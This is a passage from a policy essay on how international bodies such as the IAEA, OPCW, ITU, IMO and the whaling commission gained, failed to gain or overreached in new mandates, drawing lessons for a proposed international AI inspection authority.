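The range of subjects the IAEA covers has kept growing. In their September 2025 safety resolution, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the agency's members asked for work on pandemics, armed conflict, small reactors and the uses of AI in nuclear safety. The phrase "upon request" recurs throughout the resolution. In Schmitter's terms, the agency's scope has widened without an increase in its authority.

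The Agency has helped arrange local ceasefires around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant so workers could repair the power lines needed to cool its reactors. An IAEA official called this "unprecedented in the history of the house", according to Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*. The Statute does not mention brokering ceasefires, but Russia and Ukraine both had to agree to each one, and neither would gain from a meltdown.

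### Nuclear security, medicine and food

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made governments worry that terrorists might steal nuclear material. The Statute required the Agency to protect material in its own possession from theft or seizure, but did not mention protecting material held by others. In March 2002 the Board approved a plan to help governments protect such material with advice, training and detection equipment, and set up a fund to pay for it through donations.

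Development work was part of the IAEA's original purpose, so the agency did not have to stretch its mandate to do it. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists current schemes for cancer care, food (with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization), diseases that pass from animals to people, and plastic pollution in the sea. Scientists at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, breed new kinds of banana and sterilise mosquitoes. Governments that dislike inspections have little reason to object to this work.

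### Which work the members pay for

The budget indicates which tasks members treat as obligations. Each country must pay assessed dues, a fixed share of the regular budget, but the Agency has to raise most of its other money through voluntary contributions.

| Planned spending in 2026 | € million | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | 171.4 | Assessed dues |
| Nuclear techniques for development and environment | 48.5 | Assessed dues |
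| Nuclear power, fuel and science | 47.7 | Assessed dues |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | Assessed dues |
| Administration, including managing technical cooperation | 125.7 | Assessed dues |
| Further operational work | 159.4 | Donations still to find |
| Technical cooperation projects | 129.1 | Mostly voluntary contributions |

Verification receives 39% of the dues that cover running costs, four times as much as safety and security combined. About 42% of the planned €759 million is outside the regular budget, counting €28.2 million in unfunded building and equipment costs.

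Donations let a new programme begin without everyone's agreement, as the nuclear security programme did. But donors choose what to support and can stop paying. An inspectorate funded by donations from a few rich countries would struggle to convince others that it was neutral, so it is probably good that nuclear inspection receives a large share of the dues. An AI authority could start a small biology programme with donated money, but it would be unwise to pay its inspectors that way.

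The members limit funding even for verification. The secretariat asked for a budget that would keep up with inflation in 2026 and 2027, but the members froze the budget, cutting €51 million from the two-year proposal. Yet the Agency has gained 20 members in ten years and applies safeguards to a record amount of material. Grossi's chief of cabinet complained to Di Sario that governments now expect inspectors to fly ten hours in economy class and then go straight to work.

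### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors can do little with these powers when a government refuses to cooperate, as happened in Iran. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. By November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged plants but not to the bombed ones.

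The war resumed in February 2026. In June the two sides signed a memorandum that, in the view of Director General Rafael Grossi, required Iran to give inspectors access. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Tehran kept the main sites closed pending a final agreement. Fighting soon broke out again. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that it had last done so 20 years earlier. Russia and China voted against the move and can veto any penalty, so action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

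In late November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Before the bombing Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and could, by Grossi's estimate, yield up to ten bombs. The Agency should check such material monthly but has not seen it for almost a year and a half. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war.

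In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued that safe access is "materially impossible" during a war. He relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, specifically its rules on duties that become impossible to perform and on a fundamental change of circumstances. He added that the Agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. Iran also wants an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

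The danger to inspectors is real, and an agreement designed for peacetime audits gives little guidance on bombed plants. But Najafi's claim that Iran has not suspended its obligations is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 law, which Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) describes as suspending cooperation. The danger of visiting a site also does not explain why Iran has not sent updated reports on its uranium. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) insists that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances and that inspectors have no technical reason to stay away.

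Iran also accuses the Board of misusing a purely technical mandate for political ends, and worries about leaks now that the United States offers up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The Agency has the same legal mandate as before the war, but it has lost the knowledge that the mandate is meant to provide.

### How the OPCW came to identify attackers

The OPCW gained its new power by a vote, over Russia's opposition. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, but chemical attacks continued. From 2014 an OPCW mission investigated whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council set up a separate body, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the armed group Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's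 ally, vetoed the body's renewal, and its mandate lapsed in November 2017.

Two events then pushed governments to act. In March 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and in April a chlorine attack killed 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. Britain led a call for a special session of the OPCW's members. On 27 June they voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. If any other member asked, the secretariat could also provide expert help in identifying attackers on that member's territory.

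The supporters relied on Article VIII of the Convention, under which the members' conference oversees the Convention's implementation and must "promote its object and purpose". They reasoned that the Convention exists to end the use of chemical weapons, and that attackers who expect to stay anonymous have less reason to stop. This resembles an implied-powers argument, although the members voted on it openly.

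Russia replied that the Convention lets inspectors establish only whether an attack took place, and that assigning blame belongs to the Security Council. It argued that the members were adding a new function and therefore needed to amend the Convention. The choice of procedure decided the outcome, because a single negative vote defeats an amendment, whereas a decision of this kind needs two-thirds of the members voting. The supporters won 82 of 106 votes, or 77%.

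No court has ruled on the matter, and the WHO's failed request to the ICJ showed that the size of the vote does not settle it. But the OPCW had a better case than the WHO, because the Convention's annex on verification already requires inspectors to report anything that might identify the *origin* of a chemical weapon they investigate. Working out who used the weapon goes further but draws on much of the same evidence.

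In its first four reports, up to February 2024, the new investigation team attributed five attacks to the Syrian armed forces, including Douma, and one to Islamic State. The team looks for "reasonable grounds" for attributing an attack and does not conduct trials. In 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation. Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Security Council.

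In November 2018 the OPCW's members voted 99 to 27 for a budget that included the team, and no state left the Convention over it. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Syria's new rulers invited OPCW staff in. But the organisation's habit of deciding by consensus suffered and has not recovered.

### What the successes had in common

The Additional Protocol and the OPCW decision each followed a shocking failure. In Iraq, inspectors had missed a weapons programme, and in Syria, the only body that could assign blame for chemical attacks had ceased to exist while the attacks continued. Both new powers were close to the inspectors' existing work, so staff could use many of the same skills and samples. A group of mostly Western states also wanted the change enough to fund it through dues and extra contributions.

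These conditions help, but Fukushima shows that they are not sufficient. The accident was shocking, checking reactors was close to what the Agency already did, and rich countries could have afforded it. They still refused compulsory visits. A shock is also not necessary when the new work burdens no one, as with cancer care.

It also matters whether the affected states can refuse new powers. Each country could decline the Additional Protocol, which made it easy for the Board to approve but left gaps in its coverage. Russia had no veto at the OPCW, so it could not block the decision there as it had in the Security Council. If the AI authority needed both American and Chinese consent for new powers, it could not override a determined opponent the way the OPCW did.

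The case for new powers would also depend on the kind of failure. A disaster caused by a model that had passed the authority's tests would discredit those tests, as Iraq discredited the IAEA's inspections, and make a strong case for better ones. A disaster involving a military system that the authority was never allowed to see would give its members less reason to turn to it. The IAEA's own powers grew only on the civilian side, apart from an unfinished attempt around 2000 to verify material from American and Russian warheads.

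These few cases all come from organisations that already had inspectors, so they are better evidence about how an inspectorate grows than about how often that happens.

### Nuclear tools for inspecting AI

Krawec lists 24 of the IAEA's tools and looks for counterparts in model development and computing hardware, without taking a position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Krawec judges each by its technical difficulty, whether it needs several governments, who would want it, and how soon it could start. The study includes three worked examples to show the range.

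| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of published information | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by governments | Developers publish more about computing use, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

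The ratings mainly reflect how much can be done before a regulator exists. The hardware list scores low because nobody can yet compel companies to submit one. It would still be one of the easier places for the AI authority to start, since the authority could already enter large data centres. The database scores high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. If the authority's own staff built one and used it to decide which countries should get more inspections, they could expect the same objections that Russia made to the state-level approach.

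An inventory of chips is also less informative than an inventory of plutonium. A country's plutonium limits how many bombs it can make, whereas the same chips can run a weather forecast or train a dangerous model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* goes further and argues that AI capabilities have nothing like centrifuges to count or isotopes to measure. An inspector can weigh uranium without being able to build a bomb, but judging what a model can do may require an inspector, or another model, of similar ability. This is a strong objection to copying safeguards for the authority's model tests, and a weaker objection to copying them for its data-centre inspections. Krawec's best general suggestion, to check several independent sources against one another, would help with both.

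Wasil's doubts are more about politics than measurement. Governments created the IAEA after Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons, but in 2024 they agreed less about the danger of AI. The IAEA and the OPCW can report a violation, but they depend on powerful states to act on it. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, Russia protected Syria, and the OPCW has not formally investigated American allegations that Russian troops used chemical weapons in Ukraine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that an AI inspectorate would depend on consent in the same way.

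Wasil still thinks verification is worthwhile, and argues that an agreement could be useful even if it only allowed more time for safety research. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), an earlier study by Wasil and colleagues, suggests giving the leading AI powers permanent seats or extra votes. The IAEA's Statute similarly reserves Board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. Such privileges might persuade the United States and China to join, but they would not make either more willing to accept an unwelcome finding.

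Even accurate findings may not prevent a conflict. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, observes that hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet Iran was still bombed. It remained unclear whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors cannot easily determine. Brundage expects the same difficulty with AI. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but they might not notice a company switching off an important safety feature, which might take only minutes.

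## Why some mandates do not widen

The IAEA and the OPCW gained powers after shocking failures, but many proposals to widen a mandate lead to no change. A mandate stagnates when it stays the same even though the problem it addresses has grown or changed.

An old mandate may still be good enough. The CTBTO's sensors detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced, so the organisation seems able to do its job with roughly the mandate it received in 1996. Governments may also keep a body's mandate narrow because other organisations can do the remaining work, as when they left tsunami warnings to national centres.

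A deliberate choice to keep a mandate narrow is harder to recognise when the members disagree, because governments that block a change will usually call the result a sensible limit. One useful test is whether anyone else is dealing with the part of the problem that the mandate leaves out. Hardly anyone is checking for secret biological weapons, several organisations already run the Internet, and ships' greenhouse gas emissions fall somewhere in between.

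### Checking for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It created no organisation and no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

The Biological Weapons Convention had a failure at least as shocking as the one in Iraq. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Government experts meanwhile assessed possible ways to check compliance. At a special conference in 1994, most members supported a further working group, but the experts had left technical questions open, such as which agents to cover and in what quantities, according to a conference paper (BWC Special Conference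 1994).

In 1995 a body called the Ad Hoc Group began negotiating a verification protocol. A draft text (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997) would have required each member state to send an initial declaration to a future organisation. By spring 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete text with four main elements.

- Governments would declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites that handled dangerous agents.
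- International staff would make short, pre-announced visits to declared sites, choosing many of them at random.
- A member could ask for an investigation if it suspected that another had used biological weapons or was making them at a particular site.
- A new organisation with a permanent secretariat would run the system, much as the OPCW does for chemical weapons.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting would not fix it. The United States argued that the arms control methods used for other weapons would not work for biological ones. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample, in equipment that also makes vaccines, and can destroy it before a visit. Visits to declared sites would therefore reveal little about a hidden weapons programme but could expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.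 American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls.

The technical part of this argument is strong. Nuclear inspectors know how much plutonium a bomb takes, but there is no comparable figure for biological weapons. But the protocol's supporters thought that, even without certainty, declarations and visits would make cheating riskier, because a government would have to keep a false story consistent for years.

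The American government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 journalists revealed that one of its agencies had built a small germ-production plant from ordinary commercial parts, to find out how easily a terrorist or hostile state could do the same. The project supported the claim that such plants are hard to detect, but it was also the kind of work Washington would not have wanted to declare.

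The other members could have finished the protocol without the United States, but they did not try. Such a protocol would have left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry and biodefence programme.

The Convention now has a very small staff. In 2006 its members created an Implementation Support Unit with three people. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five members of the unit and an intern as the meeting's secretariat, whereas the OPCW employs roughly 500 people. The unit collects governments' voluntary reports on their laboratories and outbreaks but has no power to check them. It had received 117 by December 2025, a record for the sixth year in a row, according to CBW Events (2025), which reports on the Convention's meetings. More than 180 states belong to the Convention, so over a third had not sent a report.

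### What the members had agreed by late 2026

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. The United States helped start this process by proposing such a group in 2021, as CBW Events noted at the time. The group covers seven topics, including verification, and reports to a review conference in 2027.

By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had agreed on 93.5% of its draft report's text, either formally or in informal talks. The report would create one mechanism to review developments in science and technology and another to help members cooperate on the peaceful uses of biology. On verification, it would only set up another working group. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that the agreement is also provisional, because no member has to stand by any paragraph unless all members accept the whole report.

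The Netherlands led the talks on what the next group should discuss. A UN transcript lists the proposed topics as prohibited activities, agents and toxins "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery. The experts had left much the same questions open in 1994.

Doubts about verification explain the failure of 2001 better than they explain the slow progress since. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, and some of the hardest disputes concern sanctions and export licences. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, although President Trump had proposed in 2025 using AI to verify compliance with the ban. It also opposed letting donors that are not member states, such as the EU, pay into a trust fund. Once negotiators reopen a treaty, governments can bring in old grievances that have little to do with whether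 inspections would work.

The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether to use a different forum, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last session opened on 7 December with five working days left. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that Guterres told the group the Convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science.

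### The ITU and the Internet

The ITU faced a different obstacle when it tried to gain a role in running the Internet, because other organisations already did that work. The International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty, set out how national telephone networks connect and pay one another. As the Internet took over much of this traffic, some governments wanted to bring it under the treaty.

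ITU members met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have more say over Internet names and addresses. They dropped most of these proposals, but the final text included vague articles on network security and spam, and a non-binding resolution invited governments to discuss Internet policy at the ITU. On the last full evening, members voted 77 to 33 to end a debate over a sentence on states' right of access to networks. The United States then announced that it would not sign, and many of its allies followed.

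Eighty-nine states signed and 55 of those present did not, among them Japan, Canada and most of Europe. The signatories apply the 2012 rules to one another and still apply the old rules in their dealings with everyone else.

The states that refused lost very little, because other bodies were already doing the work. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinated domain names, and groups of engineers wrote the technical standards. Companies, researchers and campaigners take part in these bodies alongside governments. Western governments generally preferred this arrangement and could keep it by doing nothing. Euratom's members likewise had an alternative, because they could buy American reactors.

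The rival forum, ICANN, was not neutral, because until 2016 it managed the core of the domain-name system under a contract with the American government. For many other countries, the choice was therefore between a UN agency in which they had a vote and a system that the United States supervised. The Internet always had rules, but governments with little influence in ICANN had some reason to see the ITU's mandate as stagnant.

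### What the ITU gained in Doha

The same dispute returned at the ITU's conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The conference sets the organisation's priorities every four years. Two days before it opened, a group of African countries proposed changing how members review the 1988 and 2012 regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Some governments wanted to negotiate a new treaty, and others to stop reviewing the old one. Other proposals concerned the security of domain names, Internet identifiers and the economics of connecting networks.

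Of the ITU's 194 members, 179 attended the conference and 158 signed its Final Acts. They agreed that the ITU should help develop international AI standards, particularly for security and making systems work together, and should help developing countries build technical skills. They also adopted a resolution on radio frequencies and orbits for missions to the Moon, which Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) calls the organisation's first on lunar exploration.

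The lunar work is close to what the ITU already does. Two missions that use the same frequency could interfere with each other, and the ITU's binding radio rules already allocate frequencies and protect radio astronomy on the far side of the Moon. The AI work is newer, but the ITU's technical standards are voluntary, so governments gave up no control by agreeing to it, and the ITU gained scope but not authority, in Schmitter's terms.

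The outcome of the Internet proposals is less clear. The ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, and its closing announcement does not explain how members settled them, as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists priorities ranging from submarine cables to children's safety, but none on domain names or addresses. The ITU probably gained no new role there, but we do not know whether members voted the proposals down, withdrew them or postponed them.

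The Doha decision also gives the AI authority a possible rival. A government that disliked the authority's safety standards could say it preferred the ITU's, which it would be free to ignore. It would have no such excuse for refusing inspections, because neither the ITU nor China's new AI organisation inspects anything.

### From safe ships to greenhouse gases

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has widened its mandate much further than the ITU. States agreed its founding treaty in 1948, and it began work in 1959 as an advisory body concerned mainly with safety at sea. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled about 120,000 tonnes of oil. In 1973 states adopted MARPOL, a broad treaty on pollution from ships, and the IMO created a Marine Environment Protection Committee.

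MARPOL's parties added an annex on air pollution, Annex VI, in 1997. In 2011 they added energy-efficiency rules for new ships, which brought greenhouse gases into the treaty. The vote was 49 to 5, with China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among those opposed.

Each of these steps used the same system of certificates and checks. A ship's country of registration certifies it, and officials in foreign ports can check the certificates. The IMO itself does not inspect ships. Covering a new kind of pollution was fairly easy because it meant checking more items on the same ships.

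Shipping causes about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members set a target of net-zero emissions by or around 2050, and in April 2025 they approved a draft Net-Zero Framework to achieve it. *IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025 (2025)* describes the framework as a new chapter of Annex VI.

### What ships would pay

The draft Net-Zero Framework would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes. It would limit greenhouse gas intensity, the emissions a ship's fuel causes per unit of energy. Each year would have two limits, measured against the industry's 2008 average. In 2028, the looser limit would be 4% below that average and the stricter one 17% below.

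Owners of ships that exceed a limit have to buy "remedial units". For the first three years, these cost $100 per tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 per tonne for emissions above the looser one. Ships with emissions below the stricter limit earn credits, which their owners can save or sell.

Suppose a ship burns fuel of exactly the 2008 average intensity and emits 10,000 tonnes in 2028. It exceeds the looser limit by 4%, or 400 tonnes, which costs $152,000. The gap between the two limits is another 13%, or 1,300 tonnes, which costs $130,000. The owner pays $282,000 in total and nothing for the remaining 8,300 tonnes. By 2030 the limits are 8% and 21% below the average, and the same ship would owe $434,000.

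The money would go into a new fund, which would reward the use of very clean fuels and help developing countries. This was the most contentious part. The IMO already regulated ships' greenhouse gases, but it had never collected money for them. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, wrote that the United States and some others had strongly rejected any "UN money collection scheme".

### The vote to adjourn, and the return in 2026

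The members met in October 2025 to adopt the framework. Adoption needs a two-thirds majority of the Annex VI parties that vote. The amendment then takes effect by "tacit acceptance", which means that it binds all parties on a set date unless a third of them, or a group with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object.

Before the meeting, the United States threatened port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions against countries that supported the framework. Saudi Arabia then proposed a year's delay, and members agreed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. LISCR, which runs Liberia's ship registry, reported that the session reached no conclusion on the amendments.

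Supporters had some reason for optimism in 2026. Nearly 100 delegations spoke on the framework in the spring, and the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said the talks were "back on track" (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus*, 2026). In September the framework survived another attempt by the United States and oil producers to weaken it (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). In late November most of the states that spoke still favoured the original design, according to University College London researchers cited in *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (Ship & Bunker, 2026).

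Yet the members did not vote. They had reserved 4 December for a decision, but the IMO used that day for further negotiations. The head of the US Federal Maritime Commission reportedly threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of states that supported the framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), and countries with large ship registries joined the opposition.

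Some delegations also argued that compulsory payments fall outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). States can give the IMO a new power, but tacit acceptance suits technical rules, and here it could impose a charge on a country that had never ratified one. The Montreal Protocol's parties avoided this problem by allowing quick adjustments only for chemicals the treaty already covered.

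The meeting ended with a three-page outline that would weaken the framework in two main ways. It replaces the two limits with a single limit that splits at a date still to be settled. It also lets shipping companies invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that these investments could earn returns, so a company might profit from missing its target. Carbon Brief reported that the closing session approved the outline, but Dominguez told members that "it is not agreed text". The members apparently accepted it as a basis for negotiation without accepting everything in it.

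Under the outline, the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks resume in April 2027, and members could adopt the rules that October at the earliest if they then reconvene the adjourned session. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the United States has proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead. The United States therefore seems willing to discuss emissions at the IMO as long as payment is not mandatory.

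The IMO's other environmental work continued. In spring 2026 the same committee adopted stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic (IMO, *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session*). It also agreed to develop a binding treaty on biofouling, the build-up of marine life on hulls that spreads invasive species (IMO, *MEPC 84th session*). Both measures cost shipowners money, but neither creates an international fund or threatens the market for oil.

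### Does consensus explain the failures?

A common explanation for stagnation is that when an organisation decides by consensus, one reluctant government can stop any change. This explanation fits the Biological Weapons Convention best. At their December 2025 meeting, its members could not even agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure.

Even there, the consensus rule is only part of the explanation. A protocol would have bound only the states that joined it, so in 2001 the other states could have negotiated one elsewhere without American consent, as supporters of a ban on landmines had done four years earlier. The larger obstacle was that they needed the United States to join the protocol.

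The ITU's failure in Dubai followed a majority vote for a new treaty, which 55 countries then declined to sign. Majority voting let the ITU produce the treaty but could not make the dissenters use it. In Doha, by contrast, members agreed by consensus to expand the ITU's work on AI and the Moon, so consensus does not prevent growth when the new work places few demands on governments.

The explanation fits the IMO worst of all. Its members added energy-efficiency rules by majority vote in 2011 and postponed the Net-Zero Framework by majority vote in 2025. Some of the 57 members that voted to postpone may only have wanted more time, but a two-thirds vote for adoption looked out of reach. In 2026 Dominguez defended the decision not to vote on adoption, saying that forcing the issue could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. On this view, members look for consensus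 because they will need one another's help after the vote.

American opposition is a better explanation than consensus, because the United States resisted all three changes, but it is also incomplete. The United States proposed the new biological weapons group in 2021, and Russia and Iran have since been the main objectors. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to resist a charge on fuel, and dozens of countries refused to sign in Dubai.

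A powerful opponent does not always win. Russia lost the 2018 vote at the OPCW, but it had few ways to punish the states that outvoted it. The United States can threaten a country's exports, ships and officials. If members of the AI authority outvoted the United States on a new power, it could make those threats and also close its data centres to inspectors.

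## Overreach and the loss of legitimacy

Overreach is the risk that states a body depends on will refuse to accept its wider mandate. A state that loses a vote can refuse to comply with the result. If the United States closed its data centres to inspectors after an unwelcome decision, the AI authority would know less than it did before it gained the new power.

An international regulator overreaches when it widens its mandate in a way that loses the cooperation of countries it needs, whether or not the change is lawful or wise. The WHO's members exceeded their treaty when they asked the ICJ about nuclear weapons, and several nuclear powers opposed the request in court, but this wasn't overreach because those countries kept working with the WHO on health. A majority can also follow every rule and still drive out the one member it needs. Compulsory reactor inspections after Fukushima might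 have been an excellent idea, but they would have been overreach if the countries with the most reactors had shut the inspectors out.

Because the definition depends on how states react, nobody can be certain at the time that a decision is overreach. One government may quietly accept an extension that later leads its successor to withdraw. A decision also counts as overreach only if states are reacting to the wider mandate itself. Iran suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors in 2025 for other reasons, since the inspectors had gained no new powers. Russia objected to a new power at the OPCW, but investigators could name attackers in Syria without Russian help.

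States have five main ways to punish a body they think has gone too far. The easiest is to complain in public. They can also withhold money, as the Soviet Union and France did over peacekeeping. A third way is to refuse to comply. Keaten (2026) reported in *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human* that in November 2026 the United States was about to become the first country to stay away entirely from a regular review of its human rights record. Under the UN Human Rights Council's rules, a review cannot go ahead if the country sends nobody.

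The two remaining sanctions, setting up a rival body and withdrawing, are harder to reverse. All five do the most damage when the state imposing them has something the body cannot get elsewhere.

### From managing whaling to protecting whales

Fifteen states signed a whaling convention in 1946 to conserve whale stocks "and thus make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The convention created the International Whaling Commission, whose members set catch limits by a three-quarters majority. A member that objects within 90 days is exempt from the new limit. The Commission's power resembles the adjustment power in the Montreal Protocol, except that dissenting members can opt out.

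For decades the members of the International Whaling Commission set catch limits far too high, and several species nearly disappeared. Public opinion in many countries turned against whaling in the 1970s, and governments with no whaling industry joined the Commission. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. They presented this as a pause, and were to assess the stocks and consider new limits by 1990.

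Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Japan later withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to cut Japanese fishing rights in American waters.

The Commission's scientists then developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely catch. The chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 because the Commission kept setting aside its advice. The members accepted the method a year later but have never used it to set a commercial limit. By then many of them opposed whaling on ethical grounds, an objection that data on whale numbers could not resolve. The Commission was now suppressing the industry it had previously managed, under the same treaty.

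The ban on commercial whaling was probably lawful, because a catch limit of zero is still a limit and conservation was one of the treaty's original aims. In 2014 the ICJ ruled against Japan's "scientific" whaling in the Antarctic. The judges called the convention an "evolving instrument" and accepted that the Commission may emphasise one of its aims over another. But they added that the Commission's decisions "cannot alter" the convention's "object and purpose". They did not decide whether the ban had done so.

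In September 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission create a committee on sustainable whaling and adopt an easier voting rule. Members rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

This is a clear case of overreach, since Japan left because of the new purpose and had said so for years. But it left 37 years after the vote, and the results were mixed. Japan had been allowing its fleet to take up to 333 minke whales a season in the Antarctic under research permits. After leaving, it stopped hunting there, which left the Antarctic whales better off, and confined its whalers to its own waters, where it now sets the limits instead of the Commission.

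Other whaling countries responded differently. Norway stayed in the Commission and has hunted commercially since 1993 under its objection to the ban. Iceland left in 1992 and joined Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands that year in founding a rival body, the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission. Iceland rejoined the original Commission in 2002, with a reservation against the ban. The right to object seems to have kept Norway in the Commission, but it also means the ban does not apply to one of the main whaling countries.

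### Export controls on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, now 42, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. They decide by consensus, and each government then writes its own rules. In December 2013 they added "intrusion software" to their list, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

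The members defined this roughly as software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections, and also either extracts data or makes a program run someone else's instructions. They required licences for products that create, deliver or control such software, and for the technology used to develop it, but not for the software itself.

The last item caused the trouble. A researcher who finds a security flaw usually writes a small attack to prove it exists and sends the details to the software's maker, often in another country. Read literally, the text required a licence for that message. When the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. International companies feared they would need permission to tell their own engineers about an attack in progress. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in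 Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty.

The American government shelved its draft and went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted information that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The United States put its own version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after it agreed to the original text.

This was overreach only in a loose sense, because the United States had agreed to the rule in Vienna and then found that it could not carry it out at home. The rule depended on the cooperation of security researchers, but few of them had helped to draft it. One researcher, Katie Moussouris, later joined the American delegation as an expert and helped to rewrite the text. The mistake was fixable because critics could identify the harmful wording and because the members still shared the goal of controlling spyware. An AI authority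 that set safety standards without consulting the people who build and test models could make the same kind of mistake, and binding standards might be harder to withdraw.

### Climate and gender at the Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills and reviews each member's economy, usually once a year. Its founding articles do not mention climate or gender. Its climate work rests largely on a 2012 decision that lets staff examine any policy that could significantly affect a country's stability or its balance of payments. Staff call such policies "macrocritical", a term with no obvious limit. Liu quotes a warning in an Australian Treasury paper that the difficulty is "knowing when to stop", because almost everything in an economy could count as relevant.

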